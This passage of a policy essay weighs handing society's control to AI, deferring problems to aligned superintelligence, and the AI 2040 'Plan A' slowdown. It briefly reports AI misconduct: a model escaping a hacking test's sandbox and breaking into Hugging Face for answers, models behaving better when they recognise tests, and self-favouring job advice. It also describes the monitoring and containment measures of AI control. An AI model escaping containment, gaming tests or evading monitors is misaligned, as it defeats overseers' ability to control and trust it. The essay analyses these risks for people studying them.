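Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from human ones. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*,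 dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to job losses, and that using AI to build the next AI might need limits.

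Anthropic already relies heavily on AI for that work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September. It also notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz disagrees, and finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has said publicly for years.

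Two of Amodei's rivals had already opposed handing society over to AI. Altman told a conference in November that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", a phrase Amodei also used. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine humans controlling AI that improved itself without constraints, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report.

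Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. The accusation has some merit, because all these companies are trying to build AI that does more work with less supervision. Their leaders all reject rule by AI, but we can infer little from that about which decisions they would let AI make.

### Three degrees of delegation

Much of the dispute comes from using the same word for very different arrangements.

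| What people give to AI | Example | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Scientists ask AI to design a cancer drug | They set the goal and decide whether to use the drug |
| A class of decisions | A hospital lets AI decide which patients to treat first | They can change the rules or take the decisions back |
| The power to take decisions back | AI runs the army and the courts, and no one can remove it | Only what the AI chooses to allow them |

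Amodei's cancer drug example belongs in the top row, his February remark about life-critical cases is closer to the middle row, and what he calls governance sounds like the bottom row. His statements are consistent if he assumes that people could always take back control of life-critical decisions.

Proposals for handover vary in the same way. The blogger Scott Alexander has described five versions, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God" (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In the "God" version, as Teslo quotes it, people would first become convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned. Alexander would then rather let it choose its own direction, and humanity's, than keep giving it orders. Unless people kept some way to remove the AI, they could get their power back only if it agreed.

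A society can also slide from the middle row to the bottom one without deciding to. Suppose the hospital's AI works well for thirty years. The doctors who knew how to make its decisions have retired, no medical school teaches the skill, and every other part of the hospital has adapted to the AI's speed. The board still has the legal right to switch it off, but doing so would kill patients. Castro quotes a similar worry from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

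Gradual disempowerment is this process happening across a whole society. A right to take decisions back protects people only if they could use it without giving up more than they would accept. The hospital could limit what it would have to give up by having doctors make the decisions themselves for a week each year, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. It would lose some efficiency every year to keep an option it might never need, and a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to cancel the practice.

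### The case for handing over

The simplest argument for handing over control is that AI would make better decisions. If it diagnoses illness more accurately or prevents more disasters than any person can, insisting on human judgement leads to avoidable deaths. Mills reports that some people consider this insistence irrational or even unethical. This is a strong argument for delegating tasks and some kinds of decisions, but it doesn't justify giving up the power to take them back.

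Suppose that, on a made-up scale, human rule is worth 60, while AI rule is worth 100 if the AI has good values and 0 if it has bad ones. If people are 80 per cent sure its values are good, a permanent handover has an expected value of 80, which is better than human rule. But people could instead let the AI govern and keep the power to remove it. If they would notice bad values in time and return to human rule in half the cases where the AI has them, the expected value rises to 80 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 86.

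Permanent handover can therefore be better only if keeping the power of removal has drawbacks or dangers, and it might. Somebody has to hold that power, and a would-be dictator could capture it. If capture leads to a future worth 10, about an 8 per cent chance of capture is enough to make permanent handover the better choice. Someone who agrees with Davidson that human takeover could be worse than AI takeover has more reason to worry about capture.

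Competition strengthens this argument. A country whose AI has to wait for human approval may lose to one whose AI doesn't, so even people who want to keep the final say could end up without it. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because the ones that embrace it succeed. If human control will collapse anyway, a careful handover to a well-chosen AI could be better than an accidental one to whichever systems win the competition.

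### The case against it

Opponents can answer that self-government matters for its own sake. A brilliant dictator who made everyone rich would still wrong the people who had no say, and Amodei thinks the same objection applies to AI. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. This won't persuade people who care only about results, but they should still worry about who would hand over control. The people best placed to do it would be the few executives or officials who controlled the best AI. Choosing a permanent ruler for everyone else would be an extreme use of concentrated power, even if those few gave up their own power too.

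The decision would also be very hard to correct, because an AI wouldn't die, as human rulers do, or need supporters who could desert it. People born later couldn't undo the choice either, although they would live with it for longer than anyone who made it.

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI's values were good enough. The evidence from 2026 supports this doubt, since the newer Claude models may have behaved better partly because they recognised tests. An AI's good behaviour before it held power would also be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

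Handover also requires a different kind of alignment. An AI that reliably follows instructions is aligned in the narrow sense as long as someone instructs it. Once people stop, it has to act on its own values. A developer could therefore succeed at building obedient AI without knowing whether it would govern well.

### Whether the only alternative is not to build superintelligence

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks that most people who reject it have no workable alternative. The only less doomed option he knows of is not to build superintelligence. In his view, the other proposals either involve something worse than handover or are too unstable to last.

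Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Well-aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. His plan would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits is an attempt at something similar, but it has no penalties.

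Mowshowitz is right that rejecting handover isn't a plan. A leader who promises human control of superintelligence should be able to explain how people would overrule a system that understands every issue better than they do, while competitors let their own systems run freely. But his conclusion depends on nobody having found a stable way to keep control yet, and someone still might. His alternative, holding back, faces the same competition, because every capable developer would have to do it and someone would have to make them. Its large advantage is that people who hold back can change their minds later.

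### Control as a permanent condition or a stage

Putting control first can mean requiring human control for ever, or only until people can safely hand it over.

If human control has to last forever, solving alignment is only the first step. People would need to keep the skills and institutions that let them take decisions back, even long after most of them had stopped thinking this was necessary. They would also have to prevent competition from weakening those institutions, and the yearly risk of failure would have to keep falling. They might have to give up some benefits too, because AI could do useful things that nobody could oversee.

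If human control is only a stage, its purpose is to let people choose well what comes next, and this changes the order of the other conditions. Avoiding concentrated power has to come before any handover, since otherwise a few people would make the last important human decision for everyone. Many of the benefits could come afterwards, if an AI with good values would be better at producing and sharing them. Developers would also have to learn how to give AI values that make it fit to rule, though someone who wants permanent human control might prefer that they never try.

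People who disagree about handing control to an aligned AI can still cooperate for now, because both sides should oppose a handover to an AI whose values haven't been verified. Their disagreement would affect what they do once tests of an AI's values became convincing. Even a unanimous vote for handover would bind people who weren't yet born, whereas a parliament can usually repeal laws passed by earlier ones. A handover that each generation could vote to end would avoid this problem, but humans would then still be in control and would only have delegated a very large class of decisions.

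## Whether aligned AI can be left to secure the benefits

People can expect AI to deliver most of the benefits even if they don't let it govern them. If they keep control of superintelligence, it does what they ask, and no small group monopolises it, they could ask it to cure a disease, draft a tax or plan a settlement around another star. It would do this work far better and faster than anyone can today, so there seems little point in starting now. This is the argument for deferral, which means leaving a problem for people to solve later with the help of aligned superintelligence. If the argument is right, the third condition will mostly follow once the first two hold.

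MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject a simpler version of the argument that leaves out shared power. In that version, nobody needs to prepare for anything except alignment, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems would stop mattering, while people would use an aligned one to solve them. The paper objects partly because the people who control an aligned superintelligence might be the ones who seized power. Adding shared power to the argument meets that objection and makes deferral much more plausible. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that deferral is right in many cases, though not all.

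### Three kinds of benefit

Some benefits are much safer to defer than others, and the safest are material ones such as health, income and free time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology has raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the past century, or 2.7-fold in total. They expect another century's worth of progress to raise incomes at least as much, and an economy run by robots to raise them far more, perhaps with thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person. People already want these things and can tell when they have them, so a superintelligence that follows instructions should be very good at providing them.

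Fair distribution also gets easier to fund as the world gets richer. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, a 1 per cent tax on output would raise as much as the whole world produces today. But someone still has to impose the tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains will go to people who own capital and land, and ownership is already more unequal than income. Those owners could ignore a tax even if a superintelligence had designed it well. So whether people can defer this problem depends mostly on how widely they have shared power.

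The hardest benefit to secure is a near-best future, which Forethought defines as one at least 90 per cent as valuable as the best feasible future. A society could be rich, healthy and equal and still fall far short of this. Its citizens might not notice, so they might never ask their AI to fix it.

### How one mistake could lose most of the value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would gladly accept this future, and it's roughly what a supporter of deferral could hope to get from aligned superintelligence.

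A future with aligned AI could still contain an enormous mistake about digital minds. If these minds matter morally and people own them as they own software today, most of the beings in existence might have much worse lives than they could have had. Giving each of them a vote could also be a mistake, because digital minds can multiply quickly and would soon outvote everyone else. That would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important.

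People could also be wrong about what makes a life good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values friendship and knowledge can agree today on building hospitals. But they would disagree about a galaxy full of blissful minds that had no friends and knew nothing. The first would consider it close to perfect, while the second would think nearly all of its potential had been wasted. A civilisation could also make the mistake of staying too small. If every extra happy life makes the world better, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the value it could have had.

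Earlier societies made mistakes of this kind without noticing. Slavery and the subjugation of women often seemed normal, sometimes even to the victims. Today, tens of billions of farm animals live miserable lives each year, and most people don't think of this as a catastrophe.

In Forethought's model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, so failure on one can greatly reduce it. For example, a civilisation that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average of 0.73 but a product of only 0.033. A future that beats three-quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034, about 7 per cent of the value of one at the top thousandth, which scores about 0.48.

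This result depends on multiplying the five scores. If the value of the future were their average, the same civilisation would get 0.73 and a single flaw would matter little. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, such as the number of galaxies people settle and the value they create in each one, because settling a billion galaxies achieves nothing if everything in them is worthless. It makes less sense for a factor like art. A society with no great art has lost something, but its citizens' happiness presumably still counts in full.

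### Whether an ordinary utopia would be good enough

A future can score low on this scale without being bad. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that describing a future as a tiny fraction as good as the best one can make it sound barren. Our own world might score just as low even without its pain. Someone who mainly wants people to have good lives could reasonably be satisfied with common-sense utopia and leave everything else for later.

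The scale also implies that, if common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will reject this. Anyone who would refuse the gamble has a reason to think common-sense utopia is worth more than Forethought allows. Perhaps there's a limit to how valuable a future can be, and a solar system full of happy people already has most of that value.

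Forethought replies that most views with such a limit are also very demanding. Suppose good and bad things count separately, each up to the same limit, and one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit for good. One miserable solar system would then get more than halfway to the limit for bad, so a civilisation spread across 10²² stars would lose over half its value because of misery around just one of them.

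People can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a universe with equal amounts of happiness and misery is worth no more than an empty one, and adding a single happy solar system makes it nearly ideal. Forethought finds this very implausible. It is, but it is also very implausible that we should gamble everyone's lives when a wonderful future is available for certain. We can't use mathematics to decide which implication to accept, and the choice greatly affects how much we could lose by deferring.

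### Whether people would converge on the right values

An outcome that is very unlikely to happen by chance can still be likely when people aim for it. Hardly any arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers routinely build aircraft because they are trying to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people would aim for the best future in the same way, perhaps with superintelligent advice.

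That advice is the best reason to expect moral mistakes to disappear. AI could correct false beliefs about facts, point out bad reasoning and simulate what each person would think after a million years of reflection. This might settle many moral disputes, because they are partly disputes about consequences. But the advice can help only if people want it. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and someone devoted to a religion might ask a superintelligence how to spread it without asking whether it's true.

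Nearly everyone wants health and money, but this is weak evidence that people's values are close together. Forethought points out that both are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on wanting them might still do very different things once they had plenty of both. Two people who walk ten metres from the same place will still be close together whichever directions they choose, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so its present agreement may be a poor guide to where more reflection would lead.

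Whether there are objective moral truths also matters. If there are, careful thinkers might all discover them, but the truths could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If there aren't, people will be more willing to follow their own considered values, but there's less reason to expect those values to match. Even two people who decided to maximise pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

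A more hopeful argument is that wealth makes people generous. Another house is worth little to someone who has fifty, so even a weak wish to do good could determine what happens to most of a vast fortune. The evidence from today's billionaires is discouraging. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. This evidence is weak, because some may plan to give much more later. But new technology will create new ways to spend money on oneself, such as living for thousands of years or making copies of oneself.

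### When trade could recover the value

People who never agree can still make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, Annie hates littering and Bob wants everyone to recycle, so Bob stops littering and Annie starts recycling.

Deals about space could be much more valuable. In the auction between easygoers and bodhisattvas, for example, a majority that mainly cares about the Milky Way can keep it while a small minority fills the other galaxies with happy lives, and both get nearly everything they want. *peterbarnett's Shortform* similarly suggests that dividing resources between groups, with rules against extreme suffering, might satisfy everyone more than sharing one strange and mediocre compromise universe.

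Trade works less well when several groups want as many galaxies as they can get and would use them differently. Forethought guesses that people with the right values would be about ten times as common among those who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand has the right values, people with those values would start with about 1 per cent of the resources that these groups want. They might gain a little through deals in which one galaxy serves two purposes, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. But if each side's ideal use of a galaxy is very specific, neither gains much from sharing it.

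Threats could make trade do more harm than good. Someone could threaten to create suffering to extort resources from people who care about preventing it. Suppose resources used to create misery do 100 times as much harm as the same resources spent well do good. If people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, the harm slightly outweighs the good from the other 99 per cent. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely, which leaves a large gap in the case for relying on trade.

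Trade also fails if a dictator leaves nobody else with anything to trade, or if a majority bans whatever a minority values most. Sharing power prevents the first problem but not the second. Still, the arguments about trade and convergence have made MacAskill more hopeful. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1 per cent of the value of the best future. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

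A supporter of deferral can accept that estimate and reply that people will still have time to improve on it. If they have shared power and done nothing irreversible, they could correct a mistake about digital minds a century later, with better advice than anyone has now. That would be too late for the minds they had mistreated, but most of the future would still lie ahead. This is a good reply, but people may have to make some decisions before they have that advice, and may be unable to reverse others.

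### Problems and opportunities that come too early

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several tests for whether a problem can wait. The simplest is whether the problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it. A power grab probably would, because plotters don't need superintelligence and would already have some power. Asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance wouldn't help if the plotters controlled it.

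AI could also disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to protect it. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests the model succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts, but a future model might be just as persuasive about something false. If voters believe the false claim, they may reject better advice that comes later.

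The best chance to deal with a problem can come well before the problem arises. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may affect how many drones they build once drones are cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last important agreement had hardly changed in almost 60 years, so a careless clause written now could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

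Some solutions also take years, however good the AI's advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce at least a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people still think and negotiate at about their usual speed. They compare this to living through the past hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, so whoever is in charge when this rapid progress begins may still be there when it ends.

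Knowing the right answer doesn't remove these delays. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives voting as an example. Researchers have known for decades about better methods than giving each person one vote for one candidate, but hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new method changes who wins. A superintelligence could prove that some constitution was ideal and still fail to persuade the people who would lose power under it.

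The last kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that America and China could agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything.

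Deals about values may also be easier to make before everyone is rich. Someone today might give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Forethought warns that once that person has every comfort, more galaxies may be the only thing left to offer them.

### Improving the help before it arrives

Early work can also make AI's later help more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that collecting good data on a problem, or stating it as a precise question, could let AI tackle it a few months sooner, which is a long time if AI is making a century of progress in a decade. Governments may need an early start most of all, because purchasing rules and worries about private data could keep officials from using the best systems in a crisis. Officials also need time to learn when to trust these systems.

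The quality of an AI adviser's help depends partly on its character. If a politician asked how to weaken the courts, one AI would produce a plan, while another would refuse and suggest a way to win the next election honestly. Developers are already deciding how their models should behave in such cases, and their choices could carry over to superintelligent advisers. People who spend much of their time talking to the models will probably also pick up some of their behaviour, as an interviewer for 80,000 Hours suggested to MacAskill.

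A model that always flatters its user is especially bad for deferral, because people who plan to discover their moral mistakes with AI's help need one that will tell them they are wrong. But Forethought doubts that companies will build models that are open to changing their moral views, because they want predictable behaviour and no controversy. An AI that revises its own values is also harder to keep under control, so the adviser best suited to finding a near-best future may be the riskiest to build.

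Who gets help from AI also matters, because if only a few executives can consult superintelligence, everyone else will find it hard to check what those executives do with it.

### Three problems put to the test

The table applies these tests to an agreement to share power, rules for using resources in space, and a cure for a disease.

| Test | Sharing power | Rules for space | Curing a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
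| Could the problem arrive before superintelligent help? | Yes, since a power grab needs less capable AI | Possibly, if industry expands very fast | It already exists, but waiting rarely makes it harder to cure |
| Could the best opportunity close early? | Yes, once people know who is winning | Yes, once someone has claimed the resources | Usually not |
| Could early work improve later help? | Yes, by widening access to AI | Yes, by preparing options | Yes, by collecting data and preparing trials |
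| What can people defer? | Details of how to use the power | The final division of resources | Much of the search for drugs |

The agreement to share power has to come early, because the argument for deferral assumes that power is already shared. The hard part is making the agreement last. A country that has just built superintelligence could break its promise, so each side needs a way to enforce the deal before it knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might one day bind their automated armies to a treaty in a way that others can verify. Until that technology exists, other countries need more ordinary leverage. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all make essential parts of the supply chain for AI chips. This gives them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, but they will lose much of it if the leading country learns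 to build everything itself.

The 20 per cent example also makes agreement look easier than it is. A government that puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent will want far more than half, and its rival may be equally confident. They can't both be right, but neither will sign until one of them becomes less confident. Forecasts that both sides trust might therefore help them reach a deal as much as the wording of the treaty does.

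Waiting to set rules for space is risky, even though hardly anyone is trying to settle another star. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company or country that captured even a small part of it could overpower everyone else without fighting. More distant resources could also be claimed quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion galaxies, at 99 per cent of the speed of light, would use less than a minute of the Sun's output. They also think that settled star systems would be fairly easy to defend. If so, whoever arrived first could keep them indefinitely.

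Nobody knows how people should divide the galaxies, and a permanent answer written now would probably be wrong. It makes more sense to agree only that nobody may claim them yet. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international approval or for verified scientific purposes. Other limits could begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing by accepting these clauses today, so an advocate might get them adopted without much opposition.

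Forethought also wants major new laws to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with a temporary agreement, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. A ban on claiming anything might still need to stay in force until its members agreed on a replacement, because letting it lapse could start an irreversible race.

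The case for leaving work to future AI is strongest for curing diseases. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist who tests molecules by hand mostly helps the patients who fall ill before that AI arrives. Those patients matter, and some can't wait. But the chemist may have almost no effect on how many cures are available in fifty years.

Discovering a drug is only part of curing a disease. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that even if AI invented thousands of excellent drugs, they would still need human trials and regulatory approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. Some research is even slower; an ideal study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about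 seventy years. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases quickly could therefore do more by expanding trial capacity than by searching for another drug.

### If AI makes early work obsolete

Critics can accept these exceptions and still doubt that early work on them is worth much, since a superintelligence might read a decade of scholarship on space law in a minute and then write something better. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argued that if the risk of catastrophe is especially high in the coming years, people should concentrate on that risk until it falls. MacAskill agreed with the basic point, provided that problems that aren't urgent now will get enough attention later, but he thought people overstate the case for leaving such problems until later.

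Early work may be worth funding even if AI will very probably make it obsolete. Suppose a project on space law would be worth 100 units if its results lasted, but there's a 90 per cent chance that AI will make them useless. The project is still worth 10 units on average. That makes it a better choice than spending the same money in a crowded part of alignment research where it would do 4 units of good, but a worse one if alignment research would do 20. At a 90 per cent chance of obsolescence, early work is the better choice whenever its results, if they lasted, would be worth more than ten times as much as the alternative.

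MacAskill and Trammell's low estimate of the tractability of Flourishing already includes some discount for obsolescence, so taking off another 90 per cent for the same reason would be double counting.

The discount should also vary with the kind of work. A list of candidate drugs could suddenly lose nearly all its value. A signed treaty can't become obsolete in the same way, because its value comes from the signatories' promise, which a better text can't replace. Training experts falls somewhere in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, but they would still like a few people to understand it.

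Research done long before a technology exists can also start a field that others build on. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he thought the work was too speculative to have much effect. He now thinks it was enormously influential. One success doesn't tell us how often such work succeeds, since seminars that led nowhere tend to be forgotten.

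### Ord's sequence

Toby Ord proposed an explicit order for these problems in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about risks to humanity's future. In his three-phase plan, humanity first reaches existential security, which means making the risk of existential catastrophe low and keeping it low. It then undertakes a long reflection to work out what kind of future would be best, and only after that sets about achieving it.

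Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a dictatorship that nobody could ever end counts as one, even if everybody survives. His first phase, existential security, therefore covers much of avoiding loss of control and avoiding concentrated power. The long reflection postpones the hardest part of realising the benefits.

Ord's plan, like deferral, doesn't require anyone to know today what the best future looks like. But supporters of deferral expect superintelligence to do most of the work, perhaps very fast, while in Ord's long reflection people take their time and decide for themselves, though they could use AI to help. Forethought describes the long reflection as a state of low risk and low urgency in which people are free to decide what to do with most of their future resources. MacAskill would call it a "viatopia" if it made a near-best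 future very likely, but Forethought leaves open whether it would.

Reflection might increase disagreement. If the arguments against moral convergence are right, a thousand years of debate could produce many well-reasoned but incompatible plans for the galaxies. The long reflection would then have to end with a bargain, but it would still be useful because people can make better deals once they know what they want.

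The more serious problem is achieving low urgency at all. During an intelligence explosion, the ability to settle other star systems could arrive within years or decades of superintelligence, and any group that pauses to reflect may lose the galaxies to one that doesn't. Somebody would have to stop anyone from leaving early. An authority strong enough to do that for centuries might also be strong enough to decide for itself when the reflection ends, so people would need to agree on who controls it before the reflection begins.

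Only irreversible choices have to wait until the reflection ends. People could cure malaria and share income more fairly at any point in Ord's sequence, because neither would stop them from deciding later how best to use the galaxies.

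## A plan that delays superintelligence, and what delay costs

Ord's long reflection needs time. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes year by year how governments could arrange that time. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down enough to be ready for it, though it doesn't think they can prevent it altogether.

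Plan A responds to *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the same group, in which the race to superintelligence ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A plan that avoided both endings and left people better off would meet all three conditions. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do, and it puts the chance that they do something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. It does predict how events would unfold if they tried it.

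### Kokotajlo's five problems

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo ranks the dangers of building superintelligence. He puts loss of control first and concentration of power second, followed by a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists and other weak groups.

Kokotajlo puts loss of control first mostly because of how likely he thinks it is. He thinks people can't really control AI even now, and get by only because today's systems are fairly familiar and not very clever. He cites an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to escape the test environment during a hacking test, then broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Its goal was apparently just a high score. Kokotajlo expects later systems to run whole companies or military campaigns, with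 goals such as profit or victory, so the same kind of failure would do far more damage. In a race, those systems might also run on a design that another AI had invented the week before. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on us.

Kokotajlo treats concentrated power as the question of who gives AI its orders and values. That question matters only if somebody can control AI, so his ranking also fits the preemption argument. He fears that one to three companies could take over most of the world's work while choosing their models' values in private. They could also influence elections, because many voters will soon get their news through chatbots. In one experiment he cites, Claude was more likely to recommend a better-paid job over a more fulfilling one when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI.

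Kokotajlo ranks war third because a country without superintelligence might fight rather than wait for a rival to make its nuclear weapons useless. He ranks job losses fourth, partly because people could lose political influence along with their jobs. He worries least about terrorists because their opponents will usually have better AI, though he makes an exception for engineered pathogens.

*AI 2040* predicts that if a company did align its AI, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It therefore looks for measures that would reduce the risks of both loss of control and concentrated power, rather than leaving the second problem until the first is solved.

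### The deal and how each side checks it

In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the new president has five plans to choose from. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to race a little more carefully, using up America's lead of a few months to work on safety. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S shuts AI development down. Plan A is a deal with China under which both countries keep developing AI, but slowly.

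America has a reason to sign because it can slow down without worrying that China will overtake it. China has a reason because it's behind and would get nearly a tie. America gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps more computing power than China. Kokotajlo admits that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side, so they would have to change their minds about at least one of these. Each country regulates its own companies, and if either sees something alarming in the other's data centres, it can complain, bargain or threaten.

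The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in America, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed sites that the other can inspect.

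Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers set up the monitoring. After that, data centres that serve customers remain private, while those that train new models have to publish what they are doing. Kokotajlo estimates that developing the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could start without new technology by switching the chips off and sending inspectors to check by touch that they are cold. That would be expensive, because the chips couldn't serve customers while they were off.

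The deal also needs to fail safely, because the world keeps making chips and a race that restarted in 2035 would go much faster than one in 2029. Under Plan A, America and China can therefore each destroy the other's new data centres. American chips stop working unless China keeps sending them a code, and Chinese chips need a code from America. America also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

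### Publishing the research

Under the plan, companies that train the most advanced models have to publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, along with live records of activity at their training sites. Researchers everywhere can then look for dangerous mistakes and check whether a chief executive or a president is giving a model a hidden loyalty. Kokotajlo compares this to ingredient lists on food, which don't guarantee that the food is healthy but make it much harder to lie about.

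Publication also lets dozens of companies in different countries catch up, so no single one can dominate. Companies still keep their models' weights secret. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditors might be enough. He disagreed because a company or government could fool or corrupt a few auditors, but would find it much harder to fool its competitors and every interested academic.

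### What the added decade is for

When training resumes, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they halt at AI that matches the best human experts in almost every profession. The countries don't need to trust these systems yet, because they can still contain them. AI from other companies and countries monitors everything each system does, and testers constantly try to defeat the monitoring. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the countries stop short of building one.

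The next job is to make the expert-level systems honest. Developers in a race skip some of this work. For example, they train models on some tasks that have no proper solution, so cheating is the only way to earn a reward. With more time, they could find and remove those tasks. They could also keep using models that reason in readable English, even if models with unreadable reasoning were five times as efficient.

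Under Plan A, once the AI systems are honest enough, vast numbers of copies work on aligning superintelligence. They might invent a new kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone in ten years, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few. The plan therefore depends on what Carlsmith calls transition benefits. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail before this point, because they think somebody will approve AI that only appears honest. Kokotajlo worries most about a similar failure, in which regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake.

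If the alignment research fails, the pause can continue. In the scenario, the research succeeds, and around 2040 governments give AI the final say over a few matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders still run ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to help any of them stage a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says it comes so soon only to keep the story moving, and that if the AI systems asked for time until 2100 to be sure, people should agree.

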